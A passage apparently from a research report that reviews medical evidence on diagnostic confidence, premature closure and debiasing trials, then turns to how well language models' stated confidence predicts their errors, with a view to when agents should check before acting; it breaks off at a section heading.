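Autopsies allow a fairer test of confidence, because researchers can compare a doctor's certainty with the pathologist's findings whether the doctor was right or wrong. *The Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure* (Shojania, Burton and McDonald, 2002), a report for the US government, brings together several such studies.

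| Hospitals | Errors in confident cases | More errors when less confident? |
|---|---|---|
| 75 hospitals in England and Wales, 1959 | 16% | Yes |
| One hospital in Sweden, 1970–71 | 15% of patients under 70, 34% of those over 70 | Yes |
| South Lothian, Scotland, 1975–77 | 25% | Yes |
| Leiden, Netherlands, 1984 | 4% | Yes |
| Two hospitals in Massachusetts, 1984–85 | Not given | No significant relationship |

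The studies define errors differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Doctors in the Massachusetts study also answered a slightly different question, which was how likely they thought the autopsy was to find something unexpected.

The Leiden figures are the most useful for choosing a rule. Doctors there rated 185 cases as certain, 54 as probable and 50 as uncertain, and autopsies revealed major errors in 4%, 15% and 46% of them respectively. The ratings therefore predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.8. Checking every case except the certain ones would have caught about 31 of the 38 errors. Catching the other seven would have meant checking all 185 certain cases, or about 25 checks per error, compared with about two per error among the uncertain cases. This is direct evidence against the claim that high confidence is a sign of error, and it gives a reasonable idea of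 how many checks it takes to catch the confident errors that doubt-triggered checking misses.

The case for checking confident diagnoses looks stronger in intensive care. Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, studied 126 patients who died in a Slovenian unit. They looked for errors serious enough that the right diagnosis would probably have changed the treatment and the outcome. They found such errors in 8.7% of cases where doctors had been completely certain of the diagnosis, 10.0% where they had minor doubts and 10.5% where they had major doubts. If those rates are really so close, a hospital looking for treatable errors would do little better by checking its doubtful diagnoses than by choosing cases at random.

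But there were only 12 such errors, about five, three and four in the three groups, which is far too few to show that the rates are equal. Podbregar and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no level of certainty could predict what the autopsy would find. According to their conference abstract, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit*, the autopsy fully confirmed 60.3% of the certain diagnoses, 40.0% of those with minor doubt and 34.2% of those with major doubt. The abstract describes these differences as not significant, but a standard chi-squared test on the same percentages gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. Certainty probably did help to predict whether the diagnosis was right, though it may not have helped to predict the errors that mattered most.

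All these studies have a selection problem. Doctors request fewer autopsies when they are confident, so the confident cases that reach a pathologist may be unusual. A patient whose doctor was confident, right and able to cure the disease never appears in the figures. AHRQ's *Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure*, the report's published summary, similarly says that a fair measure of diagnosis would count every patient who received care. It also warns that many of these "errors" were not mistakes, because the available tests could not detect the disease or it looked nothing like its usual form.

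### Confidence on hard cases

An autopsy can show that a doctor who felt certain was wrong, but not whether that certainty stopped the doctor from looking further. *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (Meyer, Payne and colleagues, 2013) measured both confidence and the wish for more information. In the study, 118 American doctors worked through four written cases, two easier and two harder. They saw each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and the definitive test. After each stage they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive test, they could say what else they wanted, such as further tests, a second opinion or reference materials.

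The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly, but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. A hospital that reviewed cases only when confidence was below 6 would not have reviewed a hard case with average confidence.

More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests. This is the closest these studies come to directly observing confident doctors looking less, but it is only a correlation. A doctor with strong evidence should be more confident and order fewer tests, so the same pattern would appear if every doctor were behaving perfectly. The pattern is worrying here because the doctors' confidence barely changed with the difficulty of the case, which made it a poor guide to whether they needed another test. Difficulty did affect their behavior somewhat, since they asked for more reference materials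 on the harder cases.

There are reasons to interpret the 5.8% cautiously. Meyer and colleagues chose two cases because they were difficult, and almost any level of confidence will look excessive on cases that nearly everyone gets wrong, though the same doctors might look underconfident on easy ones. A rating of 6.4 out of 10 also doesn't necessarily mean a 64% probability. And because the doctors only named the tests they wanted, we can't tell whether those tests would have changed their minds.

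### A misleading clue, early or late

Al Essa and colleagues used misleading clues to test whether 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates would settle on a diagnosis too early. Each student diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. Four of the cases had no misleading clue, four had one at the beginning and four had one at the end. The researchers rotated the cases between groups of students, so that each case appeared in all three forms but no student saw the same case twice.

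One patient was a 45-year-old lawyer with abdominal pain. He drank heavily and had an irregular liver and spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, all of which fit cirrhosis. But he had undergone surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, and a student who gave this too much weight might conclude that the cancer had returned. The students read the history, examination findings and laboratory results on three separate screens while the software recorded how long they took.

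The experiment tested two explanations of how a misleading clue causes errors. Students should read the rest of the case faster if the clue causes premature closure, and more slowly if it leaves them with two competing diagnoses in mind.

| | No misleading clue | Clue at the beginning | Clue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 27% | 11% | 17% |
| Gave the diagnosis the clue suggested | 13% | 33% | 30% |
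| Reading time per word | 0.490 seconds | 0.436 seconds | 0.463 seconds |

An early clue reduced accuracy by more than half and reading time by 11%. These results fit premature closure and count against the competing-diagnoses explanation, at least for early clues. A late clue also reduced accuracy but did not significantly change reading time compared with cases without a clue.

The late clue makes it harder to blame the errors on closure. Students fell for it almost as often as for the early one, without reading significantly faster. Accuracy was 11% with the early clue and 17% with the late one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The clue clearly did harm, but it isn't clear that the faster reading with the early clue did any further harm. Speed is also a doubtful measure of bad reasoning. Staal, Alsma and colleagues, who studied diagnosis times in 117 hospital residents,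 note that slower reasoning is not necessarily more accurate.

The researchers' instructions may also partly explain the effect on reading time. They told the students to imagine a busy emergency room with many patients still waiting and to work as quickly as possible, and added that "the first impression is often correct". Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have amplified the results. All three conditions had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between them on their own, but students who hear that first impressions are usually right have a reason to skim once they have formed one.

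The cases were also hard for these students, who scored 27% even without a misleading clue. Experienced doctors might react differently, although the researchers say earlier studies of residents found similar effects on accuracy. The students couldn't order tests, so the study used reading speed as a proxy for their search for evidence.

More importantly here, the experiment recorded diagnoses and reading times but not confidence. Al Essa and colleagues may be right that confidence leads to closure, but these data cannot confirm it. A student might have skimmed the laboratory results because they were confident in the cancer diagnosis, or because the case seemed hopeless and 11 others were waiting.

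### Would a perfect reasoner do the same?

Norman objects that the clue was just more evidence to the students. He argues that it would also raise the probability of the wrong diagnosis in a program that only applied Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities given new evidence. Nobody would accuse that program of bias. Norman reports that he confirmed this by using AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case.

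The program would give the same answer whether the clue came early or late, as long as it had read the whole case. Norman therefore concedes that his account can't explain the difference between early and late clues, which he considers small. His reply is fair for accuracy, where the difference wasn't significant.

His account doesn't explain reading time either, since his program reads everything without effort. But a small extension might. If reading takes effort, a sensible reader who is already fairly sure will skim the rest, and only an early clue leaves much text to skim. Rational stopping and premature closure therefore predict the same pattern of reading times. The two differ in whether the student had good enough reason to be sure, which reading times don't measure.

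The thought experiment also gives the direction of the shift but not its size. Suppose the rest of the lawyer's case makes cirrhosis ten times as likely as recurrent cancer, and the clue favours cancer by three to one. A perfect reasoner would still think cirrhosis more than three times as likely, and would keep the same diagnosis. The clue changes the answer only if the two diagnoses were already close, or if the reader doesn't know how strongly the other signs point to cirrhosis.

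Al Essa and colleagues think lack of knowledge is the underlying problem. They cite their own earlier experiments, in which misleading information had no effect on doctors who knew enough about the diseases, especially the findings that distinguish similar ones. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *The causes of errors in clinical reasoning*, take a similar view. They accept that experimenters can induce biases, but say that nobody has established how much these biases contribute to real diagnostic errors. The two papers are not independent, since Schmidt and Mamede co-wrote both.

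This seems to contradict Graber and colleagues, who rarely found that doctors lacked knowledge. Graber's doctors were qualified specialists and Al Essa's participants were students, but the difference in method may matter as much. A reviewer can see from a file that a doctor stopped after one diagnosis. The reviewer is much less able to see that the doctor had forgotten which blood test separates that disease from another, and so had no reason to go on. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, which drew on the doctors' own explanations, also found premature closure among the most common errors. The paper suggests that overconfidence may sometimes cause it, and cites other work suggesting that weak diagnostic skill does.

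### Changing confidence without changing accuracy

Confidence and accuracy usually rise together, so it is hard to tell which one makes a person stop looking. Psychologists have separated them in simple laboratory tasks. In *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018) showed people a group of coloured shapes and asked whether the average colour was closer to red or to blue. In one condition, the average was only slightly red or blue, but the shapes were all similar in colour. In another, the average was more distinct, but the colours varied a lot. The researchers balanced these conditions so that people were equally accurate in both.

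People felt less confident when the colours varied, though they were no more likely to be wrong. When the researchers let them ask for more information before answering, they asked more often in that condition. This is better evidence that low confidence leads people to seek information than a correlation among doctors is. But the experiments had only 20 participants each, and varied colours may make people want another look for reasons other than low confidence.

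Confidence can also affect how people use new evidence. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, asked people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, and then showed them more dots. Increasing the movement in both directions raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. Confident people were less likely to change their minds when the new dots moved the other way. Recordings of brain activity suggested that they still processed evidence for their decision but hardly processed evidence against it.

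Everyone in this experiment saw the additional evidence, so the result concerns how people use evidence once they have it, not whether they stop looking too soon. If people behave like this outside the laboratory, making a confident doctor order another test may achieve little unless somebody else reads the result.

However, discounting contrary evidence when confident can sometimes improve decisions. In *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* (2021), Rollwage and Fleming used simulations to show that this happens when confidence reliably distinguishes correct judgments from mistakes. Contrary evidence is then usually noise, and discounting it avoids needless changes of mind. When confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, the same habit preserves errors. Discounting contrary evidence might have been safe for the doctors in Leiden, but it was not safe for Meyer's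 doctors, who faced a hard case.

Some people look too little even when they are unsure. In *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues (2020) gave a similar visual task to two samples of more than 350 people and let them ask for extra information. People with more dogmatic attitudes were about as accurate as others in their initial decisions, but they asked for extra information less often, and their requests depended less on how confident they felt. High confidence therefore did not explain their early stopping, and a rule that examined only confident decisions would miss it.

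### Cause, symptom or neither

The right remedy depends on why the search stopped. If confidence is the cause, lowering it should make a person or an agent search longer. The colour experiments support this for decisions that take a second or two. None of the studies of doctors changed confidence while keeping the evidence the same, so the claim is still a guess for diagnosis.

If confidence is a symptom of the error, misleading evidence produces both the wrong conclusion and the feeling of being sure. This fits the medical students best, since the clue misled them whether or not they read faster. Lowering their confidence might have made them reread the lawyer's file, but they would still have needed to know which findings distinguish cirrhosis from cancer. An agent about to delete a disk volume is in a similar position if it knows a lot about volumes in general but not which program at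 this company uses this one.

Sometimes doctors stop looking too soon because of their working conditions, rather than their confidence or the evidence. Japanese doctors blamed long hours, and Al Essa's students had been told to hurry. An agent doesn't get tired, but a developer can easily limit its number of steps or tell it to restore the service as fast as possible. It might then be as likely to stop early at 60% confidence as at 95%, and changing the instruction would help more than any confidence threshold.

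A developer can also make the program read the access log before every deletion, however confident the agent is and whatever reason it would otherwise have had to stop looking. Hospitals mostly lack this option, because a doctor who feels certain has to be persuaded to order a test. The next question for medicine is whether training or checklists can persuade doctors to do so.

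## Trials of cognitive forcing and other debiasing in medicine

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency doctor, proposed the best-known method for keeping doctors from settling on a diagnosis too early. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), he argued that faulty thinking underlies most diagnostic errors in emergency rooms, and that doctors can prevent many of them by learning to monitor how they think. Medical schools began teaching the method before anyone had shown that it worked. Trials since then have mostly been disappointing, though some related methods have done better.

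### What a forcing strategy asks of a doctor

The term "cognitive forcing" comes from the forcing function, a design feature that stops people from making a particular mistake. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) gives the example of a hospital that removes concentrated potassium from its wards so that nobody there can inject it by accident. A cognitive forcing strategy is much weaker because it works only if the doctor remembers to use it.

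A doctor using cognitive forcing notices a situation in which doctors often go wrong, recall the error it tends to produce, and takes a prepared step against that error. Suppose an X-ray shows a broken bone in a patient's hand. Doctors who find one fracture tend to stop searching, and the fracture they most often miss is the second one, according to a teaching handout from CORD, an association of emergency-medicine training directors. A doctor trained in the method would search the rest of the image.

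Croskerry described universal, generic and specific strategies. A universal strategy is the habit of stepping back to examine one's own thinking. Generic strategies are questions that suit almost any patient. For example, the magazine The Rheumatologist suggests asking for the second most likely diagnosis and for the one the doctor must not miss. A specific strategy is a fixed response to a known trap, such as ordering the same three tests for every deteriorating adult in hospital with chest pain. The University of Maryland School of Medicine's summary of Croskerry's paper mentions another classic trap, mistaking a head injury for drunkenness.

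The theory behind this is that people reason in two ways, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate. Fast reasoning is usually good enough, but it fails in predictable ways, so a doctor who knows where it fails can switch to slow reasoning there. Croskerry and colleagues list fatigue, lack of sleep and mental overload as conditions to watch for, along with the clinical traps.

High confidence is not on their list. They treat overconfidence as an obstacle to debiasing, possibly one of the most powerful, because doctors who trust their own judgement see little reason to question it. If doctors have to start a debiasing routine themselves, they are most likely to skip it when they feel sure.

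People often use "debiasing" to mean quite different remedies. The case of the lawyer in Al Essa's experiment, whose old prostate cancer distracted students from his cirrhosis, shows how they differ.

| Remedy | What it would mean for the lawyer's doctor |
|---|---|
| General warning about bias | Learning in a seminar that an early clue can carry too much weight |
| Bedside routine, such as a checklist or diagnostic pause | Asking "What else might this be?" before settling on cancer |
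| Structured reflection | Listing the findings that fit cancer, those that don't and those that should be present but aren't, then doing the same for cirrhosis |
| Teaching look-alike diseases | Having studied which findings separate cirrhosis from cancer |

Only the last of these gives the doctor new knowledge, and none produces new evidence about the patient unless the doctor then orders a test.

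### Training and checklists

Jonathan Sherbino and his colleagues in Ontario ran the first experiments on Croskerry's method. *The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error* (Sherbino, Dore and colleagues, 2011) was a pilot that trained 56 senior medical students but had no proper control group. Croskerry and colleagues later cited it as showing minor effects, while Sherbino's team regarded it as a failure.

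The team then ran a larger trial with a control group, reported in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014). In this trial, 145 final-year students took a 90-minute seminar and 46 others studied on their own. The seminar students practised spotting and countering two biases: stopping the search after one finding, and choosing a common disease because it comes easily to mind. More than three weeks later, the students' end-of-course exam included six relevant cases.

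| Type of case | What the students did | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two diagnoses to find | Looked for a second | 52% | 48% |
| Only one diagnosis to find | Named a second that wasn't there | 64% | 77% |
| Uncommon disease that resembles a common one | Named the uncommon disease | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The second row is the most discouraging, because students in both groups were willing to keep looking but added a second diagnosis at least as often when there was nothing more to find as when there was.

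Sherbino and colleagues didn't assign students to the trial's two arms at random. They trained the first eight groups that took the course and used the next three as controls. They had enough students to reliably detect a difference of 20 percentage points, so they could easily have missed an improvement of ten points.

The students also had to remember the method for three weeks. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) removed that difficulty in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* by having software display a checklist after every case. The checklist, called SLOW, prompted users to ask whether they were sure (S), look for what was lacking and what linked the findings (L), consider the opposite (O), and consider the worst case (W). They randomly assigned doctors and medical students to solve ten misleading cases with or without the checklist.

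People with the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for people without it. O'Sullivan and Schofield had wanted about 168 participants but ended up with about 75, so they warn that the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. But their 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more, which excludes the improvement of one case in ten that they had planned for. The bigger problem is that about three quarters of the 300 people who started gave too few usable answers. If the checklist caused a different sort of person to drop out, the two groups were no longer comparable.

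In one case that targeted overconfidence, 24% of the checklist group answered correctly, compared with 38% of the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that asking "Sure?" helped. The checklist group took about 25 minutes in total and the control group about 23, a difference that was also not significant. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some people simply clicked through the prompts.

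The researchers also interviewed 20 other doctors and students, most of whom used the checklist while thinking aloud. Those who did liked it, and the researchers judged that it made their plans safer, although they rarely changed their answers. A hospital that relied on users' opinions of the checklist would probably have adopted it.

Similar efforts have mostly had similar results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) who were told to slow down spent longer on cases but were no more accurate. A tool for spotting biases when reading heart traces had no overall effect on errors. After a workshop on bias, family-medicine residents were no better at recognizing when they were at risk of it in their own clinics.

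Hartigan and colleagues also describe an exception, a randomized trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals learned about common errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children and how to avoid them. The professionals then made fewer errors on written cases designed to provoke those errors. The training covered a single disease, so it may have worked partly by teaching people about that disease. Sherbino's seminar, by contrast, tried to teach a habit that would apply to any patient.

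### Going back over the same case

Structured reflection requires more of a doctor than a prompt does. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) tested it in Rotterdam in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*. Thirty-six residents first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases, then quickly diagnosed eight new cases. Four of the new cases looked like ones they had just seen but had different diagnoses. Finally, the residents went back over those four using structured reflection.

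| Average score on the four look-alike cases (maximum 4) | Quick diagnosis | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year residents | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents improved by about 12 percentage points without learning anything new about the patients or the diseases, so they must have gotten some first answers wrong despite knowing enough to do better. This is good evidence that thinking again can sometimes correct an error. But the residents still missed about half of the available points.

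We can't tell from the experiment whether the structure was responsible, because every resident reflected on all four cases and no comparison group had the same amount of time for a second try without it. The planted bias also had a less consistent effect than the headline result suggests. Second-year residents did worse on the look-alike cases than on the others, but first-year residents did better on them.

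In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) tested an unstructured second look. They had 47 residents diagnose 16 cases, then let them return to any case and revise the diagnosis. The residents changed only 8% of their diagnoses, and the average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2.

This gain is tiny because the residents left so many wrong answers unchanged. The revisions they did make were mostly sensible. If all of the improvement came from the 8% of diagnoses that changed, each change added about a quarter of a point on average. The residents chose which diagnoses to change, presumably the ones they doubted, so the experiment is close to a trial of checking triggered by doubt. It shows how many errors such a rule can miss when people don't know which of their answers are wrong. It doesn't show that forcing the residents to reconsider the rest would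 have helped, because they may not have known the right answers.

### Teaching the differences between diseases

If doctors can't correct an error because they don't know what separates two diseases, teaching them the difference is the obvious remedy. Mamede, De Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tried this with 91 second-year residents from eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. The residents practised comparing either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice, and received feedback. A week later, the researchers exposed them to either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. The residents then diagnosed six cases that each resembled one of the two diseases but had a different diagnosis.

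| Accuracy, from 0 to 1 | Cases resembling the disease they had just seen | Cases resembling the other disease |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on that group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Not trained on that group | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Training raised accuracy by 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 27) on the cases where the researchers had planted a misleading idea. This is one of the clearest successes in the field. Extra attention or motivation can't easily explain the result, because in the control condition each resident had received the same kind of training on the other group of diseases.

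The table supports both sides of the argument about bias. The untrained residents did much worse on diseases they had just been thinking about, so the bias was real. But teaching residents about the diseases remedied it without any warning about bias. Training made no clear difference on the other cases. The estimated effect there was slightly negative but too imprecise to rule out a gain of eight points.

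The training also has limits. Even the trained residents got 60% of the misleading cases wrong, and each group of diseases needs its own lesson, since learning about jaundice won't help a doctor whose patient has chest pain. An agent deciding whether to delete a disk volume would need similarly specific knowledge, such as that a volume used only for the annual accounts will look abandoned for most of the year, and that a scheduled job in the configuration files would show what it is for.

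### What the reviews find

Reviews that combine these trials generally find a small benefit. Lambe and colleagues (2016) covered 28 studies in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* and found that guided reflection was the most consistently successful approach. They were more positive about cognitive forcing than Sherbino was, but the studies measured success so differently that they are hard to compare. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) pooled trials of reflective strategies in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* and also found a modest improvement.

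Staal and colleagues (2022) give the most useful estimate in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*. They found 29 controlled studies, with 2,732 participants, of tools that a doctor could use while working on a case, such as checklists and guided reflection. After they removed three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand, the average improvement was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, an average doctor with a tool would do better than about 58% of doctors without one.

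An effect this small is consistent with many of the individual null results. A trial the size of Sherbino's or O'Sullivan and Schofield's would usually miss it, so a string of null results doesn't show that these tools do nothing. But the average combines quite different tools, so it may overstate the effect of a brief prompt and understate the effect of thorough reflection.

There is much less evidence on cognitive forcing alone. BestBETs, a collection of short evidence reviews for emergency doctors, searched for trials and judged only two of 615 papers relevant, one of them Sherbino's 2014 trial. More recent reviews add little to this evidence. *Teaching and learning clinical reasoning skill in undergraduate medical students* (2024) found 54 studies of ways to teach diagnosis, with reflection among the most common methods, but many didn't adequately account for confounding (other differences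 between groups that could explain the result).

### Why a second look helps in some trials and not others

The effect of a second look on accuracy depends on how often the first diagnosis is right. Suppose a second look corrects 30% of wrong diagnoses and changes 5% of right ones to wrong ones. If doctors start out 40% accurate, as the second-year residents in Rotterdam roughly were on the look-alike cases, it raises accuracy by 16 percentage points. If they start out 95% accurate, it lowers accuracy by about 3 points, because there are few errors to correct. With these figures, a second look lowers accuracy whenever more than about 86% of first diagnoses are right.

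Researchers who test debiasing choose difficult or misleading cases because they need errors to study, and a second look can help most on such cases. If an agent's 95% confidence is calibrated, only about 5% of its conclusions at that level are wrong. A benefit in these trials therefore doesn't mean that the agent should reconsider every conclusion it is sure of.

Checking new evidence can improve accuracy even when most initial diagnoses are right. If a test led doctors to correct 90% of wrong diagnoses and spoil only 1% of right ones, it would raise accuracy by about 3.5 points from a starting point of 95%. In the experiments by Sherbino, O'Sullivan, Mamede and Monteiro, however, participants could not order a test or ask the patient another question. They could only reconsider what they had already seen. These trials are therefore weak evidence about whether gathering new information works,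 and are more relevant to asking an agent "Are you sure?" than to making it read an access log.

Bringing in another person comes closer to a real check. Hartigan and colleagues describe a study in which emergency doctors systematically cross-checked each other's cases and fewer patients suffered adverse events. In another, adding independent readers of screening mammograms modestly increased the number of breast cancers detected. Second opinions on tissue samples and other scans had more variable results. A colleague may have no new facts about the patient but isn't committed to the first doctor's diagnosis.

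Experience also seems to matter. Hartigan and colleagues describe another experiment by Mamede in which deliberate analysis made residents more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. Reflection is of little use to a student who doesn't know the diseases. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that their students didn't benefit for another reason, which is that novices already reason slowly, so a forcing strategy has no fast reasoning to interrupt. On that view, experienced doctors should gain the most, although medical schools mainly teach the method to students. Staal's meta-analysis found no significant differences between subgroups, so these explanations remain plausible guesses.

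Almost all of this research uses written cases. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) reports that researchers have studied doctors' thinking mainly in experiments and simulations, and calls for new study designs that would work in real clinics. In *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2019) reviewed only studies of real patients. The 26 studies they found concerned audits and better communication, not ways of thinking.

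People sometimes cite the success of other hospital checklists in favour of diagnostic ones. The best-known successes are a surgical checklist that reduced deaths and complications, and a five-step routine that reduced catheter infections. These lists mostly tell staff to do things that are known to work, and a colleague can see whether they have done them. A doctor whose checklist says to consider the opposite can much more easily tick the box without doing it.

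### The wrong cause or too weak a dose

One popular explanation for the failures of cognitive forcing is that it treats the wrong cause, because errors usually come from a lack of knowledge. In a 2017 review, Norman, Monteiro and colleagues concluded that teaching doctors to recognize biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganize their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. The Brazilian trial, which came later, fits this explanation well.

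Staal and colleagues used Mamede's method to plant a misleading diagnosis, but it had no significant effect. Their residents also reached correct diagnoses faster than incorrect ones. If haste were the main problem, one would expect the opposite, though easy cases are both quicker to diagnose and easier to get right. But in *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, residents who had read a Wikipedia entry about a disease six hours earlier scored 0.56 on cases that resembled it, compared with 0.70 on cases resembling a disease they hadn't read about. The bias evidently exists, but it doesn't occur reliably enough to explain most errors.

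Croskerry's explanation is that researchers have tested debiasing too weakly. In *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023) argue that biases come from deep-seated habits, so an intervention has to be "explicit, forceful and sustained". They expect doctors to need several interventions, possibly including forcing functions, as well as refresher training throughout their careers. A single 90-minute seminar is far less than this. They point out that campaigns have changed other stubborn habits, such as smoking and driving without a seat belt.

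This is a fair criticism of Sherbino's trial, but it doesn't show that more intensive training would work. Hartigan and colleagues describe a longer course that made residents better at recognizing biases, but the researchers who studied it didn't examine whether the residents made fewer errors. Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie also say that people must first be skilled at detecting biases in themselves and others. That may be unrealistic, since the specialists in Zwaan's study couldn't agree on which biases were present even when they had a written case to review.

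Both explanations can be partly right. The Rotterdam residents corrected some errors just by thinking carefully, so a lack of knowledge wasn't their only problem, and the Brazilian residents resisted a bias once they knew more. The evidence is weakest for the easiest remedy, telling people about biases and hoping they notice their own.

### What set off the second look

None of these trials used high confidence as the trigger.

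| Study | What set off the second look | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Sherbino and colleagues | The student recognizing a risky kind of case | More thought |
| O’Sullivan and Schofield | Every case | More thought, with prompts |
| Mamede, van Gog and colleagues | The researchers' instruction, on four chosen cases | More thought, with a fixed structure |
| Monteiro and colleagues | The resident's own choice | More thought |
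| Mamede, De Carvalho-Filho and colleagues | No second look | Knowledge, taught a week earlier |

Sherbino's seminar was the most similar to using high confidence as a trigger for scrutiny, because it taught students to keep searching after they had found an answer. But students can find an answer without being confident in it, and the trial didn't use their confidence to decide anything. The "Sure?" prompt mentioned confidence, but doctors saw it after every case, however confident they were.

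Some diagnostic checklists come close to using the stakes as the trigger for checking. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* (2016) describes one by Graber and colleagues with ten questions for identifying high-risk situations, including whether there is a diagnosis the doctor must not miss. A doctor can answer that question without first feeling unsure.

The choice of trigger has been an open problem since the Rotterdam experiment. Stephen Pauker, who helped devise the testing thresholds described earlier, and John Wong wrote an editorial about the experiment. According to Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), they objected that the researchers hadn't considered how much time reflection takes, and said that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical". They also wrote that the experiment didn't show how a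 doctor could tell when a useful shortcut had become a harmful bias.

A direct test of confidence-triggered checking would record each doctor's confidence in a first diagnosis, then randomly assign some of the confident diagnoses and some of the doubtful ones to a check. Researchers could then compare how many errors the check caught in each group and how many correct diagnoses it made wrong. The check would have to offer new evidence, such as a test result or an independent opinion.

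If confident diagnoses are wrong 4% of the time, as in the Leiden autopsies, and a check halves that rate, such a trial would need about 1,100 confident diagnoses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With each doctor contributing one case to each group, that would take about 30 times as many doctors as the Rotterdam experiment had, but a developer could run the same number of cases through a language model in an afternoon.

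## How often confident models are wrong: tests of stated confidence

The value of a check depends on how often an agent is wrong when it is confident. Researchers measure this by asking a model questions, having it state how likely each answer is to be right, and calculating the share of right answers at each level of confidence. In tests from 2026, the share of confident answers that were wrong ranged from about 3% to more than two thirds.

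### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots these results, with stated confidence along the bottom and the share of correct answers up the side. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for unsolved mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each problem and then worked on it. The researchers removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, which left 87. The model settled nine.

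| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

In every group, the success rate is far below the stated chance of success. But the success rate mostly rises with the stated chance, and the AUROC is 0.71, so a mathematician could still use these inflated numbers to decide which problem to try first. The group above 90% contains only one problem, so the test gives almost no information about confidence that high.

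The model also made these forecasts before it started work. Confidence tends to be more informative after a model has produced an answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on math problems had an AUROC of 0.50 when it rated its chances before attempting a problem, and 0.79 when it rated them afterwards.

### What an average can hide

Researchers usually summarize a reliability diagram with the expected calibration error, or ECE. This is the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size:

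ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose an agent reaches 1,000 conclusions. It states 70% confidence in 950 of them, and 70% of those are right. It states 99% confidence in the other 50, but only 39 of those are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is low, about 0.01, even though the agent is wrong 22% of the time when it claims to be almost certain. If the agent acts without review only at 99% confidence, the ECE mostly reflects conclusions it would not act on without review. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) lists an alternative, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between stated confidence and accuracy in any group. It would reveal the problem here, but a small group can also show a large gap by chance.

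For agents, an average over all the steps of a task can hide just as much. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions by looking things up over at most six steps, and at each step asked it for the chance that its final answer would be right. On average, the stated chance was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, which only 15 runs reached. The expected calibration error over all steps was 0.125. Rescaling the confidence to match past results cut this to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, and an agent is most likely to be about to commit in the late steps.

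A more capable model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72% against 66%), but it was overconfident at every step and its expected calibration error was twice as high.

### Error rates near the top

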